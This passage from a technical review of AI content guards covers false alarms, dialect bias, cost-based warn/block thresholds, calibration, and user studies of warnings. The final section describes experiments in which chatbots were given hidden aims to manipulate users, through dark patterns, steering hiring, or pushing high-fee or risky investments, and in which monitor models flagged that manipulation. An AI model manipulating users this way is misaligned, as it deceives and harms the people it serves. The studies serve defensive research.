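| Harmful requests at three levels | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
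| The same, plus prompts from OR-Bench | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Both at three levels, plus harmless requests with violent words and a penalty for changed scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Training on harmful requests at all three levels nearly eliminated the misses, but the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm, so it flagged 16.1% of harmless indirect prompts. Adding harmless requests at the same three levels mostly fixed this, because indirect wording then appeared in both harmful and harmless examples.

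Violent words still caused false alarms. Adding 1,350 prompts from OR-Bench, a large collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, barely reduced the false alarms on XSTest and eliminated the improvement on other collections. The OR-Bench prompts are indirect requests about sensitive subjects, all labelled safe, and many attempts to talk a model into harmful answers are worded the same way. When Karne added them to the harmful requests in their original wording, recall on indirect harmful requests fell to 4%.

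The version in the last row worked better. Its training included harmless requests with violent words at every level, and penalized it whenever its score for a harmless text moved away from the original guard's. False alarms on XSTest halved, but recall on requests that use persuasion fell from 36% to 23%. An operator could reasonably prefer either version, depending on whether its users more often ask harmless questions with violent words, such as how to kill a computer process, or try to persuade the model to comply with harmful requests.

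### Harmless text that sounds harmful

XSTest, PHTest and OR-Bench test guards on harmless text that sounds harmful. One XSTest prompt, for example, asks how not to "bomb" a school test. Recent guards do well on XSTest. The guard in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) flagged 4.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, and the one in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) flagged 4.0%. XSTest has been public since at least 2024, so developers have had time to collect similar examples.

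PHTest is harder. In Manohararajah and Thangarasa's comparison, gpt-oss-safeguard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged 17.8% to 29.2% of its harmless prompts. Llama Guard 4 flagged only 6.8%, but it was much weaker at detecting harm. A guard that rarely flags anything will do well on any test made only of harmless text.

Which guard is more cautious also depends on the test. The smallest Qwen3Guard flagged more than the 4-billion-parameter version on PHTest (29.2% against 23.8%) but less on the thousand hardest OR-Bench prompts (72.7% against 82.2%). Karne's retraining results suggest being careful with OR-Bench in particular, since a guard could score well on it by ignoring indirect requests in general, including harmful ones. A low false-alarm rate on OR-Bench is reassuring only if the guard also catches harmful requests with similar wording.

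None of these rates predicts how often a guard will interrupt ordinary users. Versions of the guard in *PGuard* flagged between 6.1% and 15.4% of harmless prompts on XSTest and OR-Bench together. On ordinary harmless text, they flagged 3.7% to 5.1% of prompts and 2.3% to 2.8% of replies. Even at 3.7%, a guard would wrongly flag 37,000 of every million harmless prompts.

### Legal and medical questions

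Lawyers, doctors and their clients often have to use alarming words. Chen tested two general-purpose decision models, which pick a label without writing any text, on 238 harmless legal questions in Chinese, such as whether posting radical slogans on a foreign platform is a crime under a particular article of the criminal code. One model flagged 85 of the questions (35.7%) and the other flagged 215 (90.3%). Neither was trained for the task, so these figures are better evidence of how models behave without such training than of how finished guards behave.

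After training on similar questions, one model flagged only one question and the other flagged none. But the first model's accuracy on 2,100 general safety questions fell from 60.3% to 56.8%, and Chen had to mix general examples back into the training data to recover it. A guard tuned for a law firm may get worse at screening other content unless its developer checks for this.

Commercial services also differ on legal text. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports that, of the harmless items in its California Bar section, Amazon's Bedrock guardrail flagged 11.3% and Microsoft's Azure service flagged none. Without recall on the harmful items, it is unclear whether Azure handled the questions well or flagged almost nothing.

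Specialist vocabulary can also make harm sound harmless, as in the request about obscuring "haircuts" in asset valuations. Choi and colleagues tried to address both problems by training a guard on harmful and harmless prompts built around 2,646 financial, medical and legal terms. In this training data, a medical term appears in both ordinary and dangerous questions, so the term alone is a poor predictor of the label. On a test set checked by specialists, their guard beat WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on replies.

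Some of this lead may come from a different shortcut. GPT-4o wrote the harmful prompts by inventing risky scenarios, while the harmless ones were made by turning Wikipedia articles into questions. A guard could learn to separate the two by writing style instead of by their medical or legal content, and this could also work on the test set because it comes from the same collection.

Asking the guard is a poor way to find out which words caused a particular flag. *TRACE* compared the passages that 18 guards quoted in support of their verdicts with passages chosen by annotators, and even the best guard scored below 15 out of 100 for overlap. Changing a suspicious word and running the guard again is likely to be more informative.

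### Dialect and identity terms

False alarms affect some groups more than others. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, trace the evidence back to the comment filters of the 2010s. Dixon and colleagues showed in 2018 that classifiers could learn to treat words naming a group as signs of toxicity because abusive training examples mentioned the group so often. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive, so part of the bias came from the labels. A 2021 study of a popular toxicity service found that many prominent drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The service could not distinguish playful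 insults within a community from real hostility.

Changing the threshold may not remove such a bias. *How AI Fails* (2025) describes a public toxicity model that, at any threshold, silenced speakers of one dialect more than another for saying the same thing. The paper attributes this to training data dominated by standard American English.

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested filters for image generators. They had a language model rewrite 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful image descriptions in five English dialects. An open-source filter called NSFW-T flagged 15.6% of the harmless descriptions in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate for Indian English was about the same as for standard American English, and the rate for Jamaican English was lower, at 8.0%.

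By contrast, OpenAI's moderation service flagged almost none of the harmless descriptions in any dialect but missed most of the harmful ones. Its recall fell from 30.0% in standard English to 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English.

Unfamiliar spelling might explain these results, so the team added random typos to the standard descriptions until they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, according to an automated measure. The typos barely changed NSFW-T's false-alarm rate, which suggests that it reacts to features of the dialects themselves. The cause is less clear for OpenAI's service, because typos alone accounted for 2.8 of the 4.6 points it lost on Jamaican English.

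Kim and colleagues also retrained NSFW-T's underlying model. When the training data contained only standard English, false-alarm rates for the dialects differed from the standard rate by 11.5 points on average. When just 1% of the examples were in dialect, the gap shrank to about 0.1 points. Real dialect speech will probably require more examples, because the same language model wrote the dialect text for both training and testing, and no native speakers checked it.

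Sabadin and colleagues tested how guards handle mentions of identity groups, using cases that native-speaking experts had written or checked in eleven languages. The harmless cases include neutral mentions of a group and posts that quote hate to condemn it. The hateful cases contain no slurs or swearing. The table gives results for PolyGuard and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, counting only Qwen3Guard's "unsafe" label.

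| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

The high false-alarm rates are partly due to an unfair task. Both guards are built to judge requests to an AI model under a broad safety policy, but here they judged statements that people might post online. Some labels are also debatable, especially in French, where native-speaking annotators called 55% of the "harmless" cases hateful. The researchers are affiliated with a company that builds its own safety systems.

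The differences between languages are harder to attribute to chance. Some gap between the best and worst language is expected even if the true error rate is the same in all of them. Sabadin and colleagues calculate an expected gap of 9.2 points for ten languages with 100 texts each and a true error rate of 10%. Qwen3Guard's miss rate ranges from 8.6% to 77.1%, on about 140 hateful texts per language.

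These guards protect Hindi speakers least, but they also raise the fewest false alarms in Hindi, so an operator who looked only at false alarms would miss the problem. Lowering the threshold for Hindi would not help much. Both guards scored a hateful Hindi text above a harmless one only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, so catching more hate would mean flagging nearly as much harmless speech. A larger model does not solve this by itself. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averaged 81% on the same measure across nine languages, compared with 65% for the smallest version, but Hindi stayed at 54% and Arabic rose only from 55% to 59%.

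## Turning a score into continue, warn or block

Suppose a guard estimates a 10% chance that a reply is harmful. The system could show the reply, attach a warning or block it. The right choice depends on how bad it would be to show a harmful reply, how bad it would be to block a harmless one, and how much harm a warning prevents. An operator who puts a number on each of these can calculate the thresholds for warning and blocking.

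### Expected costs

The calculation uses five quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the text is harmful
- *M*, the cost of a miss, in which the reader gets a harmful text with no warning
- *B*, the cost of a false block
- *w*, the cost of showing a warning, such as the reader's time and annoyance, which arises whether or not the text is harmful
- *r*, the share of the harm that remains when the text carries a warning

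The expected cost of an action is its average cost over many texts with the same *p*.

| Action | Cost if harmful | Cost if harmless | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | *M* | 0 | *pM* |
| Warn | *w* + *rM* | *w* | *w* + *prM* |
| Block | 0 | *B* | (1 − *p*)*B* |

The system should take whichever action has the lowest expected cost. Warning is cheaper than continuing when *w* + *prM* < *pM*, which rearranges to

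*p* > *w* / ((1 − *r*)*M*).

The right-hand side is the cost of a warning divided by the harm it prevents when the text is harmful. Blocking is cheaper than warning when (1 − *p*)*B* < *w* + *prM*, or

*p* > (*B* − *w*) / (*B* + *rM*).

If the first threshold is lower than the second, the system should continue when the score is below the first, warn when it is between the two, and block when it is above the second.

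In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to decide. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for two classes. If the penalty is 1 for an error and *c* for declining, the system should decline whenever *p* is between *c* and 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.2, it decides only when it is more than 80% sure. The thresholds above reduce to Chow's if misses and false blocks both have a penalty of 1, and a warning has a penalty of *c* and removes all the harm.

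Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the principle of choosing the action with the lowest expected cost when mistakes have different costs. This can mean acting on the less likely possibility. A bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because it would lose so much if the payment were fraudulent.

### A worked example

Suppose missing unsafe text counts as a loss of 100, blocking safe text as 10 and showing any warning as 1, and a warning halves the harm from unsafe text. To minimize expected loss, the system should warn when the probability that the text is unsafe reaches 1 / (0.5 × 100) = 0.02 and block when it reaches 9 / (10 + 50) = 0.15.

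| Probability of harm | Continue | Warn | Block | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1.5 | 9.9 | Continue |
| 5% | 5 | 3.5 | 9.5 | Warn |
| 10% | 10 | 6 | 9 | Warn |
| 30% | 30 | 16 | 7 | Block |

The units are arbitrary, since multiplying every penalty by the same number leaves the thresholds unchanged. Treating a miss as ten times as bad as a false block puts the blocking threshold at 15%, even though about five in six texts with that score are harmless.

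Without warnings, the system would block any text scoring at least *B* / (*B* + *M*) = 10/110, or about 9%. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses the same threshold to decide which computer-security alerts to escalate, because it also treats a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm. With warnings, the system warns about texts between 2% and 9% that it would have let through, and texts between 9% and 15% that it would have blocked.

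Now suppose that 95% of the harm remains after a warning. Warning then has a lower expected loss than continuing only at scores above 0.20, but blocking already does above 0.09, so warning is never the best choice. It comes closest at 0.09, where its expected loss is 9.6, compared with 9.1 for continuing or blocking. With the other values unchanged, a warning must prevent more than 11% of the harm to be the best choice for any text. Experiments with readers are needed to find out whether real warnings do.

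As a quick test for useless actions, Elkan suggests dropping any that cost at least as much as one particular alternative, whether the text is harmless or harmful. This test would not rule out the weak warning, which costs less than blocking when the text is harmless (1 against 10) and less than continuing when it is harmful (96 against 100). Only a comparison of expected costs shows that the weak warning is never the best choice.

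### Counting every cost from the same starting point

Elkan also warns that it is easy to measure different costs from different baselines. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) appears to make this mistake in studying when a language model that moderates content should pass a case to a human reviewer. Its formula adds a cost for each error that the model lets through. When a reviewer catches an error, the formula adds the cost of the review and subtracts the cost of the error. But the cost of that error was never added, so the saving from catching it is counted twice.

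How caught errors are counted makes a large difference to the results. On one test set, the reported cost for GPT-4o mini was $127 with no reviews and $38 with 148 reviews. But the paper's figures imply a price of about 54 cents per review, so the reviews alone would have cost about $80. If each caught error counts once, the total with reviews is roughly $123, only about $4 less than without them.

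### What the rule leaves out

The rule uses a single *M*, but harms differ in severity. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment. With Elkan's figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15%, and a $1,000 payment once it passes about 4%. A system that screens text can likewise use a different *M* for each kind of harm. If *M* is 1,000 for help with weapons and the other values stay the same, the system should warn once the probability of harm reaches 0.2% and block once it reaches 1.8%. If *M* is 20 for insults, it should warn at 10% and block at 45%.

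An operator can set a separate threshold for each category if the guard gives a separate probability for each. Many published rules don't set thresholds by category. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which covers screening out planted documents before a model reads them, explicitly assumes that costs depend on the deployment and not on the document. Bachar and colleagues concede that real costs vary with severity, although their model treats them as fixed.

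The rule also ignores any warnings the reader has already had. People who get many warnings may stop reading them, which raises *r*. If *r* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the worked example, the range in which warning is best shrinks from 2–15% to 5–10%. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a similar problem for people who review the actions of AI agents. In its model, reviewers become less reliable as cases pile up, so the best threshold depends on how many cases the guard has already sent them.

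Harm can also build up over many replies. A companion chatbot might send someone a hundred replies, each with a 1% chance of being manipulative. Each falls below the 2% threshold for a warning, but if the chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one reply is manipulative. The rule still works if a hundred small harms are a hundred times as bad as one. If repeated pressure wears a person down, the rule underestimates the harm of letting the replies through.

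Finally, adding up the harm from errors hides who suffers it. A false block harms the user who wanted the text, while a miss may harm someone who has never used the service, such as the victim of a scam. Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of an error as the business a company would lose when customers left. That estimate leaves out harm to a stranger unless it drives customers away. False blocks can also fall mainly on one group, as with the image filter that flagged harmless descriptions in Chicano English nearly three times as often as in standard American English. A threshold could minimise the total harm and still be unfair to that group.

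### How rare harm changes the best action

Suppose a guard with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate screens a million replies, of which 0.5% are harmful. It catches 4,500 of the 5,000 harmful replies and wrongly flags 9,950 of the 995,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 4,500 / 14,450, or 31%. If the false-positive rate were 0.05% with the same recall, the guard would wrongly flag only about 500 replies, and its precision would be 90%.

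In the worked example, a precision of 31% is high enough to justify blocking. If the operator knows only that the guard flagged a reply, the probability that it is harmful is 31%, which exceeds the 15% threshold above which blocking has the lowest expected loss. Blocking every flagged reply would produce a loss of 99,500 from false blocks and 50,000 from harmful replies the guard still misses, compared with 500,000 with no guard.

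If only 0.04% of texts were harmful, which was the share of self-harm content in OpenAI's early sample of prompts, the same guard's precision would fall to 3.5%. With the same penalties for errors, the system should then attach a warning to flagged texts instead of blocking them on the flag alone.

Results from balanced tests can therefore mislead. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models and four specialised guards on about 1,400 texts from seven public collections, roughly half of them harmful. Hu then calculated which general-purpose model would have the lowest expected loss at different base rates. When at most 5% of texts are harmful, that model is OLMo-2-7B, which missed 54% of harmful texts but flagged only 10% of harmless ones. Hu's comparison does not include the option of flagging nothing. If misses and false alarms count equally, then at a 5% base rate OLMo would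 misclassify 12% of texts and Qwen2.5-32B, the most accurate of the six, would misclassify 18%, while flagging nothing would misclassify 5%.

Operators can correct a score for a change in base rate. Elkan gives a formula for this, which is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

new odds = old odds × (odds of harm in real use / odds of harm in the test set).

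A text with a 90% probability of harm on a balanced test has odds of 9. If 0.5% of real texts are harmful, the odds fall to about 9 × 0.005 = 0.045, which is a probability of about 4%. In the worked example, the system should then warn about the text, although it would have blocked it using the uncorrected score. On the balanced test's scale, the thresholds of 0.02 for warning and 0.15 for blocking become 0.80 and 0.97.

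The correction assumes that both harmful and harmless texts in real use are like those in the test. This is doubtful for harmless texts, since test collections often include ones chosen because they sound dangerous.

### Scores that are not probabilities

Both thresholds apply to a true probability of harm, but a guard's score may not be one. Suppose a guard gives a set of texts a score of 0.01, but 5% of them are harmful. The system would show them unchanged when it should attach a warning. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors.

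The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It compares a guard's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its own verdict, with how often the verdict is right. The calculation sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more verdicts:

ECE = Σ (share of verdicts in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

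For example, say 60 of 100 verdicts have an average confidence of 95%, but only 80% of them are right. The other 40 have an average confidence of 70%, and 65% of them are right. The gaps are 15 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points.

Two other measures score each text separately instead of grouping texts into bins. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability of harm and the true label, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Negative log-likelihood penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. In tests by Lek and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 had an unremarkable ECE of 12.7%, but its negative log-likelihood was 1.69, while no other guard exceeded 0.65. It probably made some mistakes with near-total certainty, and no reasonable threshold would catch those.

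### How well calibrated guards are

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad study, though the guards it covered are now old. It tested nine guards on twelve datasets and found that they tended to be overconfident. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% on prompts, for WildGuard, and 11.4% on replies, for MD-Judge. On one set of prompts, several guards gave most of their verdicts with confidence above 90%.

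A model could classify prompts accurately and still give poorly calibrated scores. On prompts written to get past safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 but an expected calibration error of 34.9%. A single word could also change a score sharply. The original Llama Guard gave a blank prompt a 75.5% chance of being safe, and a prompt consisting only of the word "unsafe" an 18.2% chance.

Newer guards are not clearly better calibrated. Lek and colleagues found in September 2026 that the largest Qwen3Guard had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 13.8% over seven test sets, compared with 10.9% for WildGuard and 8.8% for their own LLaDA-Guard, the lowest. Qwen3Guard's ECE ranged from 3.2% on one set of replies to 26.9% on OpenAI's moderation prompts. Much of that gap may come from differences in policy, because they ran Qwen3Guard in its strict mode, and a guard that confidently applies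 a stricter rule than the labellers did will look overconfident. Operators should therefore measure calibration against labels that follow their own policy.

Hu's results, also from September 2026, compare guards and general-purpose models on the same texts. The table leaves out one of the seven collections, which covers the morality of everyday actions.

| System | Harmless flagged | Harmful missed | ECE |
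|---|---|---|---|
| Six general-purpose models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion parameters) | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% |
| Aegis guard | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% |

All six general-purpose models were overconfident, and the guards were better calibrated on average. The guards' lead is partly due to overlap between two of the collections and the data that WildGuard and the Aegis guard were trained on. Without the overlapping results, the guards' average ECE was 13%. All ten systems date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence about the newest models.

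A model's average expected calibration error (ECE) may not show where its errors are. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 3% on harmful texts and 73% on harmless ones, because it flagged 85% of the harmless texts with very high confidence. OLMo had one of the lowest ECEs of the six models but missed the largest share of harmful texts.

Hu also asked each model to state its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. The stated confidence was better calibrated than the token probabilities for all six models, but it was worse for identifying wrong verdicts. Stated confidence may be the only option for models whose suppliers don't reveal token probabilities, such as GPT-5.4 mini.

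### Temperature scaling

The standard repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling. A guard that chooses between "safe" and "unsafe" computes a number *z*, the logarithm of the odds of "unsafe", and its score is σ(*z*), where σ is the sigmoid function. Temperature scaling divides *z* by a fixed number *T*:

*p* = σ(*z* / *T*).

A *T* above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. The operator chooses *T* by finding the value that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on a set of labelled texts. The best values for Hu's six general-purpose models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so their original scores were far too extreme. On texts not used for fitting, temperature scaling cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Mistral-7B's ECE fell from 19.8% to 3.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 36.8% to 11.8%.

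Temperature scaling can change a verdict at the thresholds in the worked example. Hu notes that it never does, which is true when the threshold is 0.5, since dividing *z* by a positive number can't change its sign. But in the worked example, a text with *z* = −4 has a raw score of 0.018, so the system shows it unchanged. With *T* = 3 the score becomes 0.21, and the system blocks it. If the operator fitted *T* on a balanced test set, the score also needs correcting for the base rate. If 0.5% of real texts are harmful, this correction lowers the score to about 0.001, and the system should show the text. An operator who applied only temperature scaling would block many harmless texts.

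The labelled texts should come from the operator's own service. Liu and colleagues fitted *T* on one small test set and applied it to others, with modest results. Llama Guard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%, and MD-Judge's on replies rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. They also tried measuring a guard's bias from its score on a blank text and correcting for it, which needs no labels. This helped most guards on prompts but raised WildGuard's ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%.

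Some scores are too extreme to repair. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guards that judge both images and text. The first gives only a label, and temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. The second guard reasons before it answers, and 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1, because the reasoning has usually determined the verdict before the guard writes it. With so few scores in between, the operator has almost no room to adjust the threshold. When limited to a 1% false-positive rate, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

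### Choosing the threshold directly

An operator with enough labelled texts from real use can choose a threshold without calibrated probabilities. The operator tries many thresholds on those texts, adds up the resulting mistakes, weighted by how serious each one is, and keeps the threshold with the lowest total. Elkan recommends this method for classifiers that rank cases well but give extreme scores.

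Developers often choose thresholds using a measure that ignores how serious each kind of mistake is. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a guard that scores texts from 0 to 100, with suggested thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose policies. If labelled texts are available, the default is the threshold with the highest F1, which doesn't account for whether missing an unsafe text is worse than flagging a safe one.

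Another common choice is Youden's J, which picks the threshold with the largest difference between recall and the false-positive rate. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, call this the optimal threshold because it balances the two rates. But these rates don't reflect how rare harmful texts are. If 0.5% of texts are harmful, there are 199 harmless texts for every harmful one, so Youden's J gives the best threshold only if a miss is 199 times as bad as a false block. Kezins and colleagues also tried a more cautious threshold, low enough to catch every harmful text in their test set. Such a threshold depends entirely on the lowest-scoring harmful text that happened to be in the test set.

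### Leaving some verdicts undecided

A guard can also abstain on the texts where its confidence is lowest and pass them to a stronger model or a person. This only requires that verdicts with higher confidence are more likely to be right. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the verdicts by confidence, so it doesn't change which texts the guard passes on first.

The standard way to judge such a ranking is to plot the error rate against the share of texts decided. The curve adds verdicts one at a time, from most to least likely to be right, and each point shows the share of verdicts so far that are wrong. The average of these error rates is the area under the curve, and a lower area means a better ranking. If five verdicts in order are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and the area is 0.20. If the two wrong verdicts had come first,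 the area would have been 0.71, although the guard would have made the same number of mistakes.

In Hu's tests, abstaining on the half of the texts where a model was least confident always lowered the error rate on the rest, but by very different amounts. The rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, and only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo. OLMo's low ECE didn't help, because its confidence didn't reliably separate its wrong verdicts from its correct ones.

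Many commercial guards return a verdict without a usable confidence score. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tried to supply one by training separate models to estimate, from a text and a guard's verdict, the chance that the verdict was right. They used 13 datasets, many of them made up of attacks, and always tested a model on a dataset it had not seen in training. The three guards they studied were right only 58% to 69% of the time on these datasets.

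The best ranking for each guard roughly halved the area under the curve, from 0.33–0.44 to 0.17–0.22. The table shows how many verdicts the guards could keep at different error rates with these rankings.

| Error rate among the verdicts kept | Share of verdicts kept |
|---|---|
| At most 10% | 24% to 36% |
| At most 15% | 38% to 52% |

So an operator who accepted a 10% error rate would still need another way to decide about two thirds of the texts or more. Faulkner and colleagues also used the correct labels for the test data to find these cut-off points. An operator without labels would not know which cut-off gives a 10% error rate, and the models' own confidence estimates would help little, since even the best-calibrated model had an ECE of 20.6%. *UniGuard* (2026) reports more success from training the guard to be calibrated. A confidence threshold chosen on familiar data then worked better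 on new kinds of input, and the guard could decide more of the texts on its own.

Faulkner and colleagues' most accurate method was to show GPT-5.4 ten examples and ask whether each of a guard's verdicts was right. For the weakest guard, its answers were correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% for trusting every verdict. But with only two labels, calling a verdict wrong is the same as giving the opposite verdict. GPT-5.4 was in effect a second, better guard, and an operator who can run it on every text might as well use its verdicts directly.

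The curve counts misses and false alarms equally, so it is unreliable when harm is rare. If 0.5% of texts are harmful, a guard that confidently passes everything has an error rate of 0.5% without abstaining, and its curve looks excellent even though it misses every harmful text. An operator can avoid this by plotting average loss instead of the error rate, with each miss weighted *M* and each false block *B*.

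## What warnings do to the people who see them

Whether a warning is worth showing depends heavily on *r*, the share of the harm that remains despite the warning. Four studies from 2026 give a first idea of how large *r* is for manipulation in chat. In each, an AI assistant tried to steer people, and some of those people saw warnings about it.

### A second model as a private adviser

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) recruited 120 people online to make four decisions each with an assistant's help. They chose between two job candidates, picked one of three investment funds, selected a strategy to pitch to a board, and decided which files a coding assistant could access. The assistant was honest in two of the tasks, picked at random, and in the other two it had a hidden aim, such as getting the weaker candidate hired or selling a fund with a high broker's fee.

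Some participants also had a "warden", a second language model that read the conversation and could send them private notes. It was weaker than the assistant and had no special training. Its instructions were to send a note when it detected clear manipulation tactics, suspicious claims or growing pressure after the user resisted, and to send nothing when a request looked routine or any concern would be speculative. Each note gave a risk level, a short explanation and one thing the user could do. The warden could not block or change anything the assistant wrote.

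Manipulative assistants achieved their target decision 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The drop was 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the board pitch. The 19-point drop for hiring was not statistically significant.

The explanations in the notes may have mattered. In the team's simulations, where language models played the users, manipulative assistants succeeded 23 points more often when the warden could send only a fixed notice of risk. This is weak evidence about people, because the simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did.

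### When the warden mistook advice for steering

Because half the assistants were honest, the study also measured the harm from false alarms. Among people with an honest assistant, the share who made the right decision was 8.6 percentage points lower when they had a warden. The drop was largest in the hiring and investment tasks.

An honest hiring consultant discusses both candidates' weaknesses, but the warden too often treated this as steering. In one note, it warned that the consultant was raising doubts about a candidate right after the user said they preferred that person. A manipulator might do this, but so would any consultant who thought the user was about to make a mistake.

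In the investment task, participants were supposed to maximise their returns, and honest brokers favoured the fund with the highest expected return. The warden sometimes presented this as manipulation, which encouraged users who were already worried about the worst case to play safe. In one conversation, a manipulative broker was pushing a fund called Harbor, and the warden wrote a note telling the user to stick to calculations that favoured another fund, Anchor. In a different conversation, it wrote a note warning the user that an honest broker kept emphasising Anchor. The warden seems to have reacted to the broker's persistence without checking whether the recommendation was right.

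Other false alarms did less damage. When an honest coding assistant asked to read a folder, warned users usually offered to upload the specific file or paste in the text instead, so the work could continue. In the board pitch, people with honest assistants made better choices with a warden than without one.

Showing fewer notes might help. In the simulations, high-risk notes were more than twice as common with manipulative assistants as with honest ones, but medium-risk notes were more common with honest assistants. An operator who showed only the high-risk notes would probably avoid many false alarms but miss some manipulation.

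Per 100 conversations, the warden prevents 35 bad decisions if the assistants are manipulative and causes 8.6 if they are honest. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the warden does more good than harm only when at least 8.6 / (8.6 + 35.0), or about 20%, of conversations are manipulative. If a manipulated decision is ten times as bad as rejecting good advice, that threshold falls to 2.4%. A warden that watched every conversation with a mostly honest assistant could therefore easily make people's decisions worse.

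### Alerts during the conversation

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) compared several ways of warning people. In the study, 150 Americans used a GPT-4o chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then research a work presentation. The chatbot had instructions to use a dark pattern in 10 of its 28 replies. These patterns included flattery, lopsided praise for one product and a claim to have human memories. Participants made a decision after each of these replies. In one reply, the chatbot warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative.

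The team measured compliance, the share of these decisions in which people did what the chatbot favoured. Each group had 30 people.

| Group | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 71.7% |
| Briefing on dark patterns beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a dark pattern | 59.3% |
| Immediate warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Immediate warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

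A separate language model checked every reply and triggered the immediate warnings. When it detected a dark pattern, an animated dog beside the chat barked, named the suspected pattern and asked the user a question about the exchange.

Only the dismissable warning had a statistically significant effect compared with no intervention. The team had expected the written reply to work best, because it forces people to stop and think. The other methods may still work, since the experiment was too small to detect modest effects reliably and both briefings came fairly close to significance. The two kinds of immediate warning did not differ significantly from each other.

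People could flag any message they thought contained a dark pattern, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones, and no intervention significantly changed this. Some may have seen no point in flagging a message that had already triggered a warning. An operator who relied on users' reports to find manipulation would miss most of it. The dismissable warning also barely changed people's later ratings of how much manipulation they had seen.

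The study is less informative about harm. For example, after flattering the user, the chatbot made an ordinary suggestion, and anyone who accepted it counted as complying, even if the suggestion was sensible. The hotel choice is a better measure because one option was plainly worse. Half of the people without an intervention (15 people) picked the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those with dismissable warnings (4 people). But the groups were small, and nobody had to pay for the hotel or stay there.

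The experiment also had no group with an honest chatbot. People who could dismiss the warnings got about 13 alerts each, roughly four of them on replies that were supposed to be harmless. The experiment doesn't show whether those alerts put anyone off good advice.

### Disclosures taken from the assistant's own plan

The largest effect comes from DISARM, the interface Smith and colleagues built to name manipulative tactics during a conversation. In their study, 488 people asked a Gemini model for advice on a subject they felt unsure about. The model had a hidden, harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

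After the model's third reply, 238 participants got a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply. Clicking the tag highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic and explained the hidden aim it might serve. The other 250 participants talked to the same model without the notice or tags.

Participants rated how true a related statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved 15.3 points towards the model's aim without disclosures and 3.3 points with them, a 78% reduction.

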